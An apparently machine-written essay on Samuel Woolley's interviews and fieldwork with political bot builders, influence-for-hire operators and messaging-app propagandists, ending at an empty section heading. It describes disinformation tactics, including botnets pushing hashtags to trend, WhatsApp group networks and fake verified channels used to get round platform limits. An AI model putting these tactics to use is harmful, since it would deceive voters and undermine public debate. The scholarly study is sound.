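# Samuel Woolley's interviews and fieldwork with the makers of political bots and propaganda

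## How Woolley finds, interviews and observes the people behind political bots

Samuel Woolley is a communication scholar who studies political manipulation on social media by interviewing and observing the people who carry it out. He trained first in anthropology and worked as an organising fellow on an Obama campaign before beginning a doctorate at the University of Washington in 2013. He told the American documentary series Frontline (*Sam Woolley*, transcript, March 2018) that in those years he noticed a lot of noise on Facebook and Twitter from accounts that looked suspect. He raised this with Philip Howard, the professor who later supervised his dissertation. According to Woolley's *Academic Curriculum Vitae* (2024), he managed a Washington project on the subject from 2014 to 2016, directed research at the Computational Propaganda Project at Oxford from 2015 to 2017, and led the Propaganda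 Research Lab at the University of Texas at Austin from 2019 to 2024. He then moved to the University of Pittsburgh, whose staff profile, *Samuel Woolley*, lists him as the first holder of an endowed chair in disinformation studies.

The fullest record of how Woolley works is *Manufacturing Consensus* (2018), his doctoral dissertation on the 2016 US presidential election. His 2023 book with the same main title also covers other countries.

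### Terms and questions

A bot is a program that does online tasks a person would otherwise do by hand. Many are harmless, such as one that posts a newspaper's headlines. A political bot runs social media accounts automatically to manipulate public opinion, usually by passing the accounts off as real people. A botnet is a group of bots run by one person or organisation. The Oxford team concluded from interviews with bot makers that one person could feasibly control hundreds of bot accounts on Twitter (*Resource for Understanding Political Bots*, Oxford Internet Institute, 2016).

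A sockpuppet is a false online identity run by a real person. In one chapter of his dissertation, Woolley reserves the word for accounts that humans operate, but a few pages later he applies it to accounts that humans and software run together. By the time of his interview with Hendrix (2023), *Samuel Woolley on Manufacturing Consensus*, he had settled on human-run fake accounts. The difference matters because a researcher who looks for signs of automation will miss a sockpuppet whose owner types every message. Computational propaganda, the broadest of these terms, means the use of algorithms, automation and human effort to spread misleading political information over social media, so it covers botnets, sockpuppets and organised groups of people posting under their own names.

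Woolley wants to know who builds political bots, for whom, how, why, and with what intended effect. In the dissertation's introduction, he words the last question as what impact the builders believed their tools had, but in the methods chapter he asks what impact bots have on political communication. Interviews with builders can answer only the first version. Woolley acknowledges this in his conclusion, where he says that he makes no causal claims and does not try to measure effects on voters.

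Woolley goes to the makers of political bots to learn their reasons. Readers can fairly assume that a person who types a tweet wants to convey something, but Woolley argues that the motive is much harder to see when a script assembles and sends it. A thousand identical messages could come from a campaign contractor, a volunteer with some programming skill, or someone who earns money when readers click through to a page of advertisements. The accounts themselves rarely show which. Many carry no personal details, and they often vanish because the platform removes them or their owners take them down to avoid leaving a trail. He regards large-scale analysis of posts as a complement to his own work, useful for finding out how many bots were active and what they posted about.

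People often took Woolley for a data analyst. In Detroit in March 2016, he told a Clinton campaign worker about his interest in bots. The man began to stare past him, then said he could not help with computer science. Woolley replied that he was a social scientist and wanted to hear what the man knew, and the man started talking.

### Ten months around the 2016 campaign

Woolley's fieldwork ran from the beginning of February 2016 to the weeks after the November election. He gives its length as "over nine months" in one place and about ten months elsewhere. Campaign staff move from state to state and do much of their work online, so he did not stay in one location. He went to Michigan and New York for the primaries, the state contests that choose each party's candidate, and met reporters and technical staff in several other cities.

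Woolley studied three groups. The first two were campaigns, including the outside firms and contractors they hire, and journalists. He had planned to make civil society organisations the third, because he had seen well-organised political non-profits use bots in other countries, but he changed his mind after conversations in Detroit. Students queuing for a Clinton rally told him that friends of theirs used bots to spread political news on Twitter. At a Clinton call centre the next day, someone described a friend whose bot on the dating app Tinder sent her matches reasons to vote for Bernie Sanders, Clinton's rival for the Democratic nomination. Because none of these bot users belonged to an organisation, Woolley replaced the third group with "digital constituents", his term for citizens who use bots in politics without working for a campaign, news outlet or organised group. He included only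 people inside the United States, so this part of the study excludes the Russian operators of 2016.

Woolley carried out more than 40 interviews across the three groups. His interviewees included software developers, artists, lawyers, teachers and political consultants. They ranged in age from their late teens to their fifties and in politics from conservative to liberal, with some anarchists. Not all of them built bots, although Woolley writes at one point that they did. He quotes an employee of the Republican National Committee, campaign marketing staff, and people who tracked bots without making any. The total therefore includes people who knew the trade but did not build bots, and he does not break it down by group. The dissertation also draws on interviews from 2015 and 2017, so some of them took place outside the campaign months.

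Woolley told Frontline that when the wider project began, it took "months and months" to reach anyone who built bots. After the first one or two had talked, others followed through snowball recruitment, in which earlier interviewees introduce the researcher to new ones. Many of his first contacts made bots for comedy or social criticism, and because the community in the United States and Britain was small, they could introduce him to other builders or point him towards companies worth investigating. By early 2018, researchers across the project had interviewed more than 80 bot makers. Hackers he met in Central and Eastern Europe, who had spent time in Ukraine, wondered at first whether he worked for the CIA.

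Woolley told Hendrix that the makers of political bots talked to him largely out of pride. Before 2016 few outsiders had heard of political bots, and the builders thought their work was new and clever. Others believed in the cause they served, or liked to boast about the money they had made. After the election, with the press and the platforms on the alert, he found it harder to get people to speak and turned to former employees, many of whom he found through LinkedIn. As with all testimony of this kind, an informant who enjoys telling the story has reasons to embellish it.

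For each interview, Woolley made contact, explained the project and asked for consent. He then held the interview, took notes, and wrote a thematic memo, which sorted what the person said by topic so that he could compare interviews. He recorded audio unless the interviewee asked him not to, and filled in a sheet on each person's background and coding experience. He gave every informant a pseudonym to protect people who were sharing confidential or politically sensitive information and to let them speak freely. The project followed the ethics rules of the universities of Washington and Oxford and of its public funders in the United States and Europe.

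The dissertation identifies interviewees by names such as "Cassidy" or "Elmira", with an interview date and sometimes a city, so readers have to take Woolley's word for who they are. He dates his interview with a bot maker called Arthur to September 2016 in the text but to September 2017 in the list of references. The discrepancy matters because the study is about what people knew and said during one election.

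Alongside the interviews, Woolley did participant observation, the anthropological method of learning about a group by spending time with it and joining in its activities. He knocked on doors for Sanders in Manhattan's Chinatown and the Bowery. In Detroit he made calls and sent texts for Clinton, then joined her staff at a planned victory party for the Michigan primary, which she lost. Woolley says he wanted to learn how the campaigns were organised and to get past the many volunteers to the people who knew about digital strategy.

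The Trump campaign was less open. Woolley went to its headquarters twice, and staff turned him away both times. He corresponded with people who worked for the campaign, talked to supporters at events, and eventually interviewed contractors and marketing specialists who had worked for it, including Cassidy and Elmira. He saw something of the Democratic campaigns from inside, though only as a volunteer, but most of what he learned about Trump's digital work came from what people chose to tell him.

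Woolley came across Cambridge Analytica almost by accident, before it was famous. During the New York primary he went to a thinly attended meeting at a technology shop in Chelsea, where the firm was presenting its work for Ted Cruz, one of Trump's Republican rivals. Its chief data scientist and its director of sales explained in detail what they called "behavioral analytics". This was a sales pitch, which is weak evidence of what a product can do. The firm later worked for Trump and drew sensational press coverage for its supposed ability to target voters by personality.

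Informants regularly contradicted one another about what had happened and how campaigns had used automation. To sort out the discrepancies, Woolley compared their stories with news reports, documents, archived social media posts and the accounts of other people who had been present. He also subscribed to every campaign's mailings and took screenshots of suspect accounts before they could disappear. This checking works well for events that left a public trace, but less well for a private order to buy bots, which may have left none. He describes no fixed rule for choosing between two stories when the outside material was inconclusive.

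### Tracing a group of accounts to their owner

One early case shows how Woolley could trace posts to a person. In February and March 2016, he was following several Twitter accounts that seemed connected. They posted identical or nearly identical messages on similar schedules and had similar profile and banner pictures. When one tweeted, the others were regularly the first to like or repeat it, within seconds. They wrote almost nothing of their own and mostly shared articles from far-right and conservative sources.

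Later that year, the Oxford Internet Institute told the public to look for the same kinds of signs: timing, content, and the pattern of connections between accounts. These can suggest that accounts are automated or work together, but they do not show who is behind them.

Woolley's lead came from the profiles, which all listed the same websites. The sites were shells that carried shoddy advertisements and showed no information about their owner. But anyone can search a domain name's registration records unless the owner has hidden them, and the records for these sites all named the same owner. Woolley found an email address and wrote to him.

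The man declined a formal interview but replied that he was just a regular person with coding knowledge who kept several accounts for sharing material about conservative politics. Public information indicated that he was a retired software developer living on the East Coast. After the exchange, he added his real name to the profiles, which had previously carried no personal details, and announced that he was a person, not a bot. The accounts were posting every three to five minutes at all hours, and Woolley concluded that software was doing much of the posting. Woolley writes that the man saw the accounts as extensions of himself.

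The registration records and the man's reply are good evidence that one private citizen was running what looked from outside like a coordinated operation. Woolley's other conclusions are less certain. He inferred the automation from the pace and pattern of posting, and does not report that the man described his tools. He also states that the man was not working for a campaign. This fits the evidence, since the accounts attacked Clinton without promoting any candidate, but Woolley relied on a short email exchange and a search of public sources, which might not have revealed a hidden client. The linked sites carried advertisements, so the man may also have been earning money.

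Woolley calls this the first of many such contacts and reports that his attempts to connect other makers to campaigns mostly turned up nothing. He points out that registration records lead to the less careful owners, so the technique produces a biased sample. A professional with something to hide would probably have hidden the registration too.

### Following the bots as well as the builders

Ethnography is the study of a group through long, close contact with its members. Woolley extends it to software and calls this "ethnography of information". Besides talking to builders, he followed particular bot accounts over time, took notes on how they behaved, and saved information by hand on hundreds of accounts that used some degree of automation. When he knew a bot's builder, he could compare what the bot did with what the builder had wanted it to do, and he found that the two often conflicted.

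The mismatch arises because a bot interacts with people and other programs whose responses its builder does not control. Woolley's standard example is Tay, a non-campaign chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Its designers meant it to learn from conversation, but hostile users soon got it to repeat hateful phrases. In a milder case, the team of a newsroom designer he calls Leah built a bot to pass readers' questions to reporters and to supply polls and headlines. Many readers found the combination confusing and the messages annoying. Woolley concludes that a bot is best understood as a "proxy" that acts on its maker's behalf but is not wholly under the maker's control. Researchers therefore cannot reliably infer a builder's intentions from what the bot did, or the reverse.

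Woolley could seldom make the comparison, because he rarely knew who had built a given bot. He found it overwhelming, and at times futile, to follow tens of thousands of accounts of unclear origin that kept disappearing and often posted nonsense. He admits that he relied more on what people told him than on what he saw the bots do. Five years later he was still urging other researchers to take up the idea, and suggested to Hendrix that they could build their own bots and study how these interact with others.

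## What campaign workers and bot builders said in the 2016 US election

### Campaigns and their contractors

Several people with experience of American campaigns told Woolley that they had known about political bots before 2016. The bluntest was an informant he calls Jane, who had served on several high-profile campaigns and was working for the Republican National Committee when he reached her in April 2016. She told him she had absolutely seen campaigns use social media bots, in presidential races and "lower down the ladder". But she thought they were a waste of money, because "likes and retweets don't equal votes". In her experience, digital teams tried anything that might work, and bots were one legal tactic among many.

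Jane is a fairly good witness because she had little reason to exaggerate a practice she thought useless. But Woolley does not report her naming any particular campaign, and she does not appear in his list of interviews. Her phrase about throwing things against the wall to see what sticks also appears earlier in the dissertation, where he attributes it to digital consultants and gives the date of another informant's interview. Readers cannot tell whether two people used the same words.

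A Republican consultant told Woolley that he knew of campaigns that had used bots to boost a candidate's following or vilify an opponent. Woolley also told Frontline about a well-placed party figure who said campaigns had used bots since 2010 to make candidates look popular and called the practice a "nonissue". Woolley gives neither man a pseudonym in these passages, so either may also appear elsewhere under one.

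Everyone who described campaign bots and whose party Woolley identifies is Republican. Woolley and Guilbeault (2017), in *Computational Propaganda in the United States of America*, an earlier paper on the same fieldwork, wrote that Republicans made particular use of bots in 2016. The interviews alone cannot support a comparison between the parties, because Woolley reports no similar accounts from Democratic insiders. He quotes Jessie, who worked in marketing for Clinton, on the campaign's attachment to methods from the Obama years, but not on bots.

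Three informants discussed who might have bought bots in 2016: Cassidy, a digital strategist who did contract work for the Trump campaign; Elmira, a digital marketing specialist who worked for the campaign; and Eastwood, who had worked on several high-level Republican campaigns. All three suggested that any buying took place deep in the ranks of consultants, not among official campaign staff. Cassidy and Eastwood also said that unofficial efforts to boost Trump's posts with automated likes, reposts and messages supported the campaign's professional social media work. According to Woolley, his informants could offer no convincing evidence that either the Trump or the Clinton campaign had bought bots.

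Woolley attributes the missing evidence to how campaigns report their spending. They must report it to the Federal Election Commission, but the commission does not track the details of payments to subcontractors. If a campaign pays a consulting firm, and the firm pays a contractor who buys bots, the public filing can show only the payment to the firm. A purchase could have stayed hidden this way, but the filings would look the same if nobody had bought bots.

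Fortune's *Are Trump and Clinton Buying Fake Twitter Followers?* (2016) pointed out that finding automated accounts among a candidate's followers does not show whether the campaign paid for them. Woolley nevertheless argues that bots were, and remained, a strategy of mainstream campaigns and their subcontractors. He has testimony for this from earlier elections, but only hints for the two presidential campaigns of 2016.

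### The accounts that attacked Ted Cruz

The best-documented case of bots working for one candidate came from outside Woolley's interviews. On 8 April 2016, Patrick Ruffini, a conservative strategist who had once run online campaigning for the Republican National Committee, posted a series of tweets about suspicious accounts. The accounts were urging people who had received automated phone calls from the Cruz campaign to complain to the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates such calls. Ruffini published a spreadsheet of the accounts, and RedState's *If you ever wondered where all those Trump trolls on Twitter, Facebook* (2016) quoted his count of 465.

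Most of the accounts had no followers, copied one another's messages and mixed advertisements with politics. Ruffini calculated that in one month they had sent almost two million tweets, about 400,000 of them about Trump, and had retweeted Trump's social media director nearly 15,000 times. The Daily Dot (2016) reproduced his tweet about another pro-Trump account, which had 89,600 followers although it had not existed on 1 March. Many of the listed accounts disappeared or went quiet soon after Ruffini shared the spreadsheet. Woolley saved posts from one of these accounts, which also sent Russian memes and advertisements for fake followers.

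Ruffini published the list, so other people could inspect the accounts, whereas they cannot check a pseudonymous interview. The copied messages are strong evidence of coordination, but they do not show who was in charge. Ruffini told Politico that there was "a very conscious strategy" to delegitimise opposition to Trump, but he was part of the movement against Trump's nomination, and the retweets show only whom the accounts promoted. The advertisements for fake followers could mean that a commercial operator ran the network and rented it out, perhaps to a contractor, a donor or an enthusiast.

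Cruz's campaign spokesman, Ron Nehring, later described something similar under his own name. In Roll Call's *Cruz spokesman saw suspicious Twitter activity in 2016 campaign* (2017), he said that hostile comments flooded his Twitter feed whenever he criticised Trump on television, but not when he criticised other Republican candidates. The accounts had no identifiable profile picture or location and used similar buzzwords. Nehring did not know where the accounts came from, and angry Trump supporters posting anonymously could have produced the same pattern.

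### Citizens with their own bots

Woolley called the bot users he had heard about in Detroit "digital constituents" because they were part of the American public, mostly voters, and were using software to take part in an election. The term "civil society" did not fit them, and he also found it too vague to define.

Arthur, who worked in social media strategy and made political bots, told Woolley that almost anyone could launch one. Siri, an amateur builder from New England, said she had seen many ordinary people start launching bots during the primaries. Twitter made this easy by letting outside programs post, like and retweet through its open application programming interface (API). People who could not write such a program could use free services like If This Then That to set simple rules for what an account should do. Woolley gives Walter as an example of a builder who relied on these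 services, but describes him in one place as an out-of-work software developer who was "not a great coder" and in another as someone who had never learned to code.

Mayer, a computational researcher, said that she could run several thousand automated accounts on Twitter but was lucky to keep 15 going on Facebook. When Facebook caught her automated profiles, it suggested that she turn them into pages, where it allowed more automation. This worried Woolley because strangers discuss politics with one another on pages and in groups, whereas personal profiles mostly reach friends and family.

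The most extreme citizen builder in the study is Olaf, a retired software engineer in the Midwest. He claimed to run several thousand political accounts on Twitter, and hoped his opinions there would make him well known enough to be hired as a television pundit. Woolley saw several of the accounts. Each had tweeted hundreds of thousands of times, and some more than a million. Most of the other citizen builders ran ten or twenty accounts, or at most one or two hundred. Woolley calls Olaf unique among them, although Mayer also said she could manage thousands.

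Woolley calls this spread of the technique the "democratisation" of propaganda, meaning that private citizens can now do what once took a government, a party or a rich organisation. Most of the citizen builders he studied were software developers or did other work connected with coding, social media or the internet, so the change reached a fairly narrow group. The change also depended on decisions by the platforms. In Democracy Paradox's *Samuel Woolley on Bots, Artificial Intelligence, and Digital Propaganda*, a podcast interview about his 2023 book, he said that Twitter had shifted the advantage back towards people who could pay by closing open access to its API.

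Woolley goes further and says that citizens' bots accounted for the largest share of propaganda, false information and political attacks in the 2016 election. His interviews cannot establish this, because he met only builders who could be found and were willing to talk, and contractors with confidential clients had good reasons to avoid him.

### What the citizens wanted

Woolley divides the citizens' motives broadly into money and conviction, which sometimes overlapped. His main example of someone motivated by money, Jestin Coler, comes from the press rather than his own interviews. Coler ran fake news sites and earned more than $10,000 a month from ads on them. Roger, a New York technology worker who built bots in his spare time, told Woolley that bots could start and boost the conversations that brought readers to such sites.

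A few months after the election, Woolley came across information about a method for spreading political messages and earning advertising money from visits to links. Small teams ran Facebook accounts partly by hand and partly with software, and used them to introduce a political idea or a link into a group's discussion. Once real members began to share it, the accounts left the discussion, and their owners often deleted them. Mayer said she had tested similar techniques, but Woolley does not report seeing such an operation himself.

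Many of the people who acted from conviction thought they were helping their country. An amateur builder from Illinois pointed out that he broke none of Twitter's rules and said bots had always had a place on the site. Walter built bots that argued with his political opponents. He found this cathartic, and the bots kept likely trolls busy without him having to argue with them himself.

Other people made bots as art or open commentary. Harry built his first bot to confront people with how alien algorithms are. Pan, an educator and software developer in Chicago, made a Twitter bot that posted facts about nuclear weapons and disarmament from a public database. It had more than 50,000 followers and did not pretend to be human. AJ, a journalist, made a bot that retweeted whatever politicians said about gun control. Woolley uses AJ's term "information radiator" for bots that reporters use to pass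 on facts continuously.

Pan's bot does not meet the definition of a political bot, because it deceived nobody about what it was, but Woolley still calls Pan a prime example of a citizen bot maker. Woolley's group of digital constituents therefore includes both people who faked crowds and people who published facts through honestly labeled bots, so its size is a poor measure of how many citizens were spreading propaganda.

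### How fake popularity could become real

Woolley uses the term "manufacturing consensus" for making a candidate or idea look more popular than it is so that real people join in. He adapted the term from *Manufacturing Consent*, in which Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky argued that the mass media help powerful groups control public opinion.

First, someone sets bots to follow a candidate, like and retweet the candidate's posts, or repeat a hashtag. These tasks need no sophisticated software. With enough activity, the platform's algorithm may list the subject as trending. Reporters who watch the trending lists, or who treat follower counts as a sign of support, then write about it. People see the numbers and the coverage and conclude that the candidate has momentum, and some of them join in. Jam, a data scientist who had built bots to support political parties unofficially, compared this with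 planting supporters in a crowd. Instead of 50 people cheering, he said, there could be 5,000 bots backing everything the candidate did.

The evidence is good for the early steps of this process and weaker for the later ones. Woolley saw accounts that inflated numbers, and builders told him that they ran them. Cassidy told him that Trump had wanted from the beginning to set the media's agenda by moving so fast and talking so loudly that reporters could not keep up, which describes the candidate's style and does not require bots. An unnamed campaign worker whom Woolley described to Frontline linked news coverage to online traffic. This person's side meant to drive so much traffic around an issue that "the media can't resist covering it". Even hostile coverage could count as success. Woolley said that many on the far right were pleased when the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against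 antisemitism, declared their cartoon mascot Pepe the Frog a hate symbol, because people who had never heard of it now had.

Woolley told Democracy Paradox about an earlier case in which a message from bots did reach the news. During the 2010 special election for a Massachusetts Senate seat, conservative activists in Iowa used automated accounts to accuse the Democrat, Martha Coakley, of being anti-Catholic, and news organisations repeated the accusation. Woolley calls this "information laundering", because a claim from fake accounts gains credibility when a respectable source repeats it. Coakley lost, but that does not show that the accusation caused her defeat.

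The informants could say least about whether real supporters joined in. In the dissertation, Woolley writes that the popularity that bots gave Trump "undoubtedly" had an effect. The interviews fit better with what Woolley and Guilbeault had written a year earlier, that the tactic "theoretically" galvanises support and that strategists often did not know whether their bots had changed what people read.

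Some of the dates also make the testimony harder to use. The 2017 paper dates Cassidy's remarks about Trump's strategy to November 2016, but the dissertation dates them to September, when he could not have known who would win. In an interview that Woolley lists under May 2016, Eastwood said that Trump "won the election on social media". Eastwood may have meant the Republican nomination, which Trump had almost secured by then, or the date may be wrong.

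### Confusion and ranking algorithms

The bot builders Woolley considered most advanced told him that much of their work was meant to confuse people, and that they did not need to change anyone's mind. They said confusion left a gap that the loudest group or candidate could fill, an idea they took partly from Russian disinformation. Many other people he spoke to, including experts, thought political bots existed to amplify partisan news and inflate followings.

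Woolley supports this finding with only a few interviews. Those from August 2016 match the dates for Jam and a software engineer called Ziggy, while another, from November 2017, matches nobody in his list. By late 2017 the press had written extensively about Russian methods, which may have influenced how a builder described his own work. Saying that the goal was confusion also makes a builder look more successful if his messages persuaded nobody.

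The same chapter describes bots that their makers did not intend people to read. These accounts often had no picture, no description and hardly any followers, so they would have fooled few users. They posted a hashtag repeatedly to push it onto the trending list, where real users and reporters would see it. Woolley presents this as part of the strategy of confusion, but a builder could use it just as well to promote a candidate. His source is an interview from November 2017, so it is weak evidence of what builders were doing during the campaign. The idea still matters for judging bots because an account that no human answers may affect what people see.

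Some attacks aimed to silence people. Ziggy said that messages from several thousand automated accounts were far more powerful than those from one or two human trolls. In October 2016, bots and trolls used the hashtag #thelist to threaten Jewish journalists. A researcher who had spoken to several of the targets told Woolley that many stopped covering the far right for a time. Another informant, a journalist and activist, said that bot attacks had driven him off Twitter.

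### Who answers for a bot

Woolley's idea of the bot as a proxy also affects who should take the blame for what it does. Harry emphasised the distance between a bot and its builder, who in his view gives it its functions and then gives up most of the control over what it does. Pan thought bots did only what people told them to and carried all their makers' biases. But he had noticed that Twitter users saw his bot as a machine and therefore as innocent. He said that if he had typed the same posts himself, they would have expected him to reply and held him accountable.

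After the Oxford team identified certain accounts as highly automated, one American developer wrote to Woolley to insist that he was a person who used software, not a bot. His account tweeted almost every second. He regarded it as an expression of his own views, although the program produced the posts.

Woolley argues that there is always a person behind a bot and that this person is responsible "to a degree", though he does not say to what degree. He asks what should follow when a bot that learns from other users says something its maker never expected, and leaves the legal question open. That problem is real for chatbots, but it hardly arises for the accounts on Ruffini's list. Those accounts copied one another's messages, and someone who sets 500 accounts to repeat a sentence can predict quite well what they will do.

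Roger and Pan both saw bots as tools, and Roger was wary of calls to ban them from Twitter. Woolley agrees that banning all bots would mean blaming the tool for what its user does, and would remove bots like Pan's along with the fake crowds. His account of responsibility works best when one person has the idea, writes the program and runs the accounts, as Olaf did. If a consultant orders the bots, a subcontractor builds them and a candidate benefits, the builder may be carrying out someone else's intentions, and the idea of a proxy does not settle how the three should share the blame.

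## Later interviews with influence-for-hire operators, messaging-app propagandists and AI vendors

### Operators who sell influence

Woolley could not reach most of the contractors who might have sold bots in 2016. His 2023 book gives more room to influence-for-hire firms, which clients pay to shape opinion online, often covertly. Park (2026) picks out two operators in *Samuel Woolley, Manufacturing Consensus*, a review of the book. Carlos Merlo, who works in Mexico, is nicknamed the "King of Mexican Fake News". "Hernan" rents out the profiles of rising influencers to political campaigns and is a growth hacker, someone who exploits how a platform works to make content look popular.

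A rented profile belongs to a real person with real followers. It is neither a political bot nor a sockpuppet, so a search for automation or false identities would miss it. Unless the influencer discloses the deal, followers cannot tell that a campaign is behind a post. Growth hackers may also use phone farms, banks of phones that run many accounts at once, to get past a platform's bot detection and push a hashtag onto the trending list.

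A nickname like Merlo's is good advertising. The bot builders of 2016 talked largely out of pride, but a commercial operator who boasts to a researcher may also be trying to attract clients, so claims about reach need outside confirmation.

In *The Changing Face of Computational Propaganda*, a set of slides from around the 2020 election, Woolley quoted three American strategists who described some related services as ordinary marketing. Lamorak explained how a campaign can find people by where they have been. The client gives a data company an address, and the company collects the identifiers of mobile phones that were within a perimeter around it, going back six months or more. The client can then upload the list to Facebook and advertise to those people. Enide, who worked on such advertisements, said that people tell pollsters they mind this use of their data but that "nobody cares", since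 so few of them use ad blockers. Low use of ad blockers is weak evidence of consent, because people may not know what a campaign has collected.

Kay was recruiting front-line workers to tell their own stories online, with smaller influencers to pass the stories on. This is closer to ordinary campaigning than renting a profile, because the workers were describing their own experience. But in both cases followers see a person they like and may not know that a campaign organised the posts.

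Jonathan Corpus Ong and Jason Vincent Cabañes studied the trade in the Philippines independently of Woolley. For *Architects of Networked Disinformation* (2018), they interviewed 20 people who worked on disinformation campaigns and observed accounts and communities online. They found a hierarchy in which advertising and public relations strategists designed the campaigns, influencers with anonymous accounts spread the messages, and lower-paid workers ran fake accounts that made the messages look popular. Many of the strategists had respectable day jobs and took political clients on the side. People at every level were reluctant to call themselves trolls.

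Ong and Cabañes interviewed people at several levels of a single industry in the Philippines, so their study is better suited than Woolley's 2016 fieldwork to showing who gives orders to whom. Woolley's informants could only suggest that if anyone bought bots, it was the consultants. The hierarchy in the Philippines makes that suggestion more plausible, but it is not evidence about American campaigns.

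### From one researcher to a team

Woolley did the fieldwork himself in 2016, but at Texas he worked mostly through the Propaganda Research Lab, whose members interviewed people in many countries and often published with him. The slides list more than 50 interviews about messaging apps in Brazil, India, Mexico and the United States, and more than 30 with people who used location data in the 2020 American election. The team also did what Woolley calls "digital fieldwork", analysed news reports, and traced memes and viral posts.

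*Covert Campaigns* (Olaizola Rosenblat, Trauthig and Woolley, 2024), a study of how propagandists use messaging apps in elections, gives the lab's fullest account of its later method. The team first emailed researchers and members of civil society groups, then asked them for introductions to activists and propagandists. It also used contacts from the previous seven years. After the interviews, the researchers labelled passages by topic and merged the labels into broader themes. Woolley had recruited interviewees differently in 2016, when bot makers often introduced him to other bot makers. Introductions that start with activists and academics may lead to different people, such as operators who have left the trade or whom the activists already know about.

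A team can cover more languages and elections than one person and compare what people in different countries say about the same app. But the researchers spent much less time watching people work. *Covert Campaigns* describes the New Delhi "war room" of the Indian National Congress, the main opposition party, where staff ran several phones and computers at each desk. Its account of method describes interviews and coding, but no fieldwork comparable to the weeks Woolley spent as a volunteer in 2016. The endnotes mark many of the interviews as online, including those in Nigeria and Mexico.

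Short visits could still produce good evidence. In the Indian state of Maharashtra, Inga Trauthig, the lab's head of research, photographed a campaign poster telling people that they could get their voter registration through a QR code. The code led to a website that belonged to a politician from a far-right Hindu nationalist party and asked for the visitor's phone number. According to Olaizola Rosenblat and colleagues, organisers commonly recruit people into WhatsApp groups this way. Other people could check the poster and the website, unlike a pseudonymous interview.

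### Why the team turned to messaging apps

An encrypted messaging app is a chat service, such as WhatsApp or Signal, on which only the sender and recipient can read some or all messages. Researchers had counted suspicious posts on Twitter, which were public, but they cannot do the same in a private WhatsApp group unless someone lets them in. But on Telegram, anyone can read a public channel, and only one-to-one "secret chats" have end-to-end encryption. WhatsApp's channels also lack it.

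The lab's first large study of the subject was the Center for Media Engagement's *Encrypted Propaganda* (October 2020). The team interviewed 32 people in the United States, India and Mexico who either produced propaganda for the apps or were experts on it. In the slides, Woolley gave early findings from the wider project. Political groups were running increasingly complex top-down campaigns, and material moved back and forth between closed chats and politicians' Twitter posts. Much of the apps' power came from "relational organizing", or campaigning through people who already know one another. In Brookings' *Countering Disinformation and Protecting Democratic Communication on Encrypted Messaging Applications* (2021), Gursky and Woolley added that people feel safe believing what they receive because they trust their close communities, while the apps make it hard to trace a message's source.

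The Center for Media Engagement's *Political Talk in Private* drew on interviews with 21 "makers and trackers" of propaganda in Indonesia, Myanmar, the Philippines and Ukraine, conducted between June and October 2021. Its main finding was that propagandists adapted their material to messaging apps instead of reusing what they had made for traditional media. They also used these apps, which were built for private talk, to "blast" content to many people at once. Users often chose the apps more to stay in touch with family and friends than for encryption, which helps explain why they might be less suspicious of a political message there than of one from a stranger on Twitter.

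Trauthig, Martin and Woolley (2024), in *Messaging Apps*, used 68 interviews from 11 countries to examine authoritarian politics. They built on the idea of an "informational autocrat", a popular ruler who keeps power mainly by manipulating information. Trauthig said in The Daily Texan's *UT researchers find encrypted messaging apps can benefit authoritarian propaganda* (2023) that state propagandists tailor their content to each app's features. Her example was India's governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which has people who make material specifically for WhatsApp and spreads it by forwarding. The BJP governs through contested elections, so the example shows that the technique is useful to ruling parties in democracies as well as to autocrats.

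### Makers, trackers and repeated interviews

Olaizola Rosenblat and colleagues carried out 92 new interviews in 2023 and 2024 in eight countries: Bolivia, Hungary, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Turkey, Tunisia and the United States. In their summary, they write of interviews with "purveyors of political propaganda in 17 countries", but according to their appendix, the 17 countries come from earlier interviews, from 2021 to 2023, which they used as background. The interviewees included current and former propagandists, but also activists, fact-checkers, journalists and academics, and the authors do not say how many belonged to each group.

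A legal adviser to Bolivia's legislature said that people posing as government offices on WhatsApp spread hateful rumours. As an outsider, she could describe what was circulating but was poorly placed to know who ran the groups or what they wanted. In Mexico, by contrast, the team spoke to people who had run a fake channel themselves and could explain how they built it and what they hoped to gain.

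The samples also seem to overlap. The endnotes to *Covert Campaigns* cite interviews about the Philippines from September and October 2021 and one about Ukraine from August 2021. These are probably also in the 21-interview study, which covers the same dates and countries. The 32 interviews published in 2020 may be part of the 50 or more in Woolley's slides. Together, the 2020 and 2021 studies, the paper on autocrats and the new interviews for *Covert Campaigns* come to 213 interviews. Trauthig and Woolley's book *Encrypted Propaganda* (2027), which has the same main title as the 2020 study, draws on only about 180, from 14 countries. The book may have left some out, but it would be a mistake to add the published totals or to treat agreement between the studies as independent confirmation.

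### How operators spread a message

The interviews for *Covert Campaigns* are most useful for showing how operators work. Operators start building a network of groups months or years before an election. They join existing groups, including ones unrelated to politics, and create others from phone numbers that they collect door to door or buy from data brokers. An IT specialist for the BJP described layers of groups for headquarters, states, districts and individual polling booths. Usually only the booth groups were public, and the party used the rest for internal communication.

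WhatsApp lets a user forward a message to five chats at a time, or to only one if the message has already been through a chain of five or more forwards. But a group can hold 1,024 people, so forwarding a message to five full groups can reach about 5,000. A consultant who worked mainly with the BJP said that WhatsApp had objected to his side's automated creation of groups. In 2024 Indian operators therefore added new numbers slowly to existing groups. Some numbers belonged to ordinary voters and others to fellow propagandists, who manufactured consensus by hand, taking turns posting political content and supporting it where few outsiders could see.

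The Mexican operators copied the name of Animal Político, a respected news outlet, and got WhatsApp to verify their channel. They posted misleading stories, arranged for people to react to them, and forwarded the posts to other groups. Each forwarded post carried a "view channel" link that brought in more readers. The operators used the channel's success to sell their services to local politicians until the channel disappeared. They assumed somebody had reported it, but they never heard from WhatsApp. They did not tell the researchers how long the channel had lasted.

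In Nigeria, propagandists obtained WhatsApp business accounts, which allow mass messaging, although WhatsApp bars parties and campaigns from using the service. Some got a fake business verified on X and then showed WhatsApp the X account as proof that the business existed. Others impersonated film actors. In India, several officials from both the BJP and Congress said they avoided the business service because they feared that WhatsApp would notice and close their other accounts too. The interviews thus revealed a tactic that people had considered and rejected, which leaves no messages to find, although the officials also had a reason to say they had obeyed the rules.

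The authors present their findings as lessons for the 2024 elections, but their account of how Ukrainian consultants got round the rules on Viber, another messaging app, comes from interviews in 2021 and 2022. Platforms often change their limits and prices, so an operator's description of a loophole can go out of date within months.

### The survey of app users

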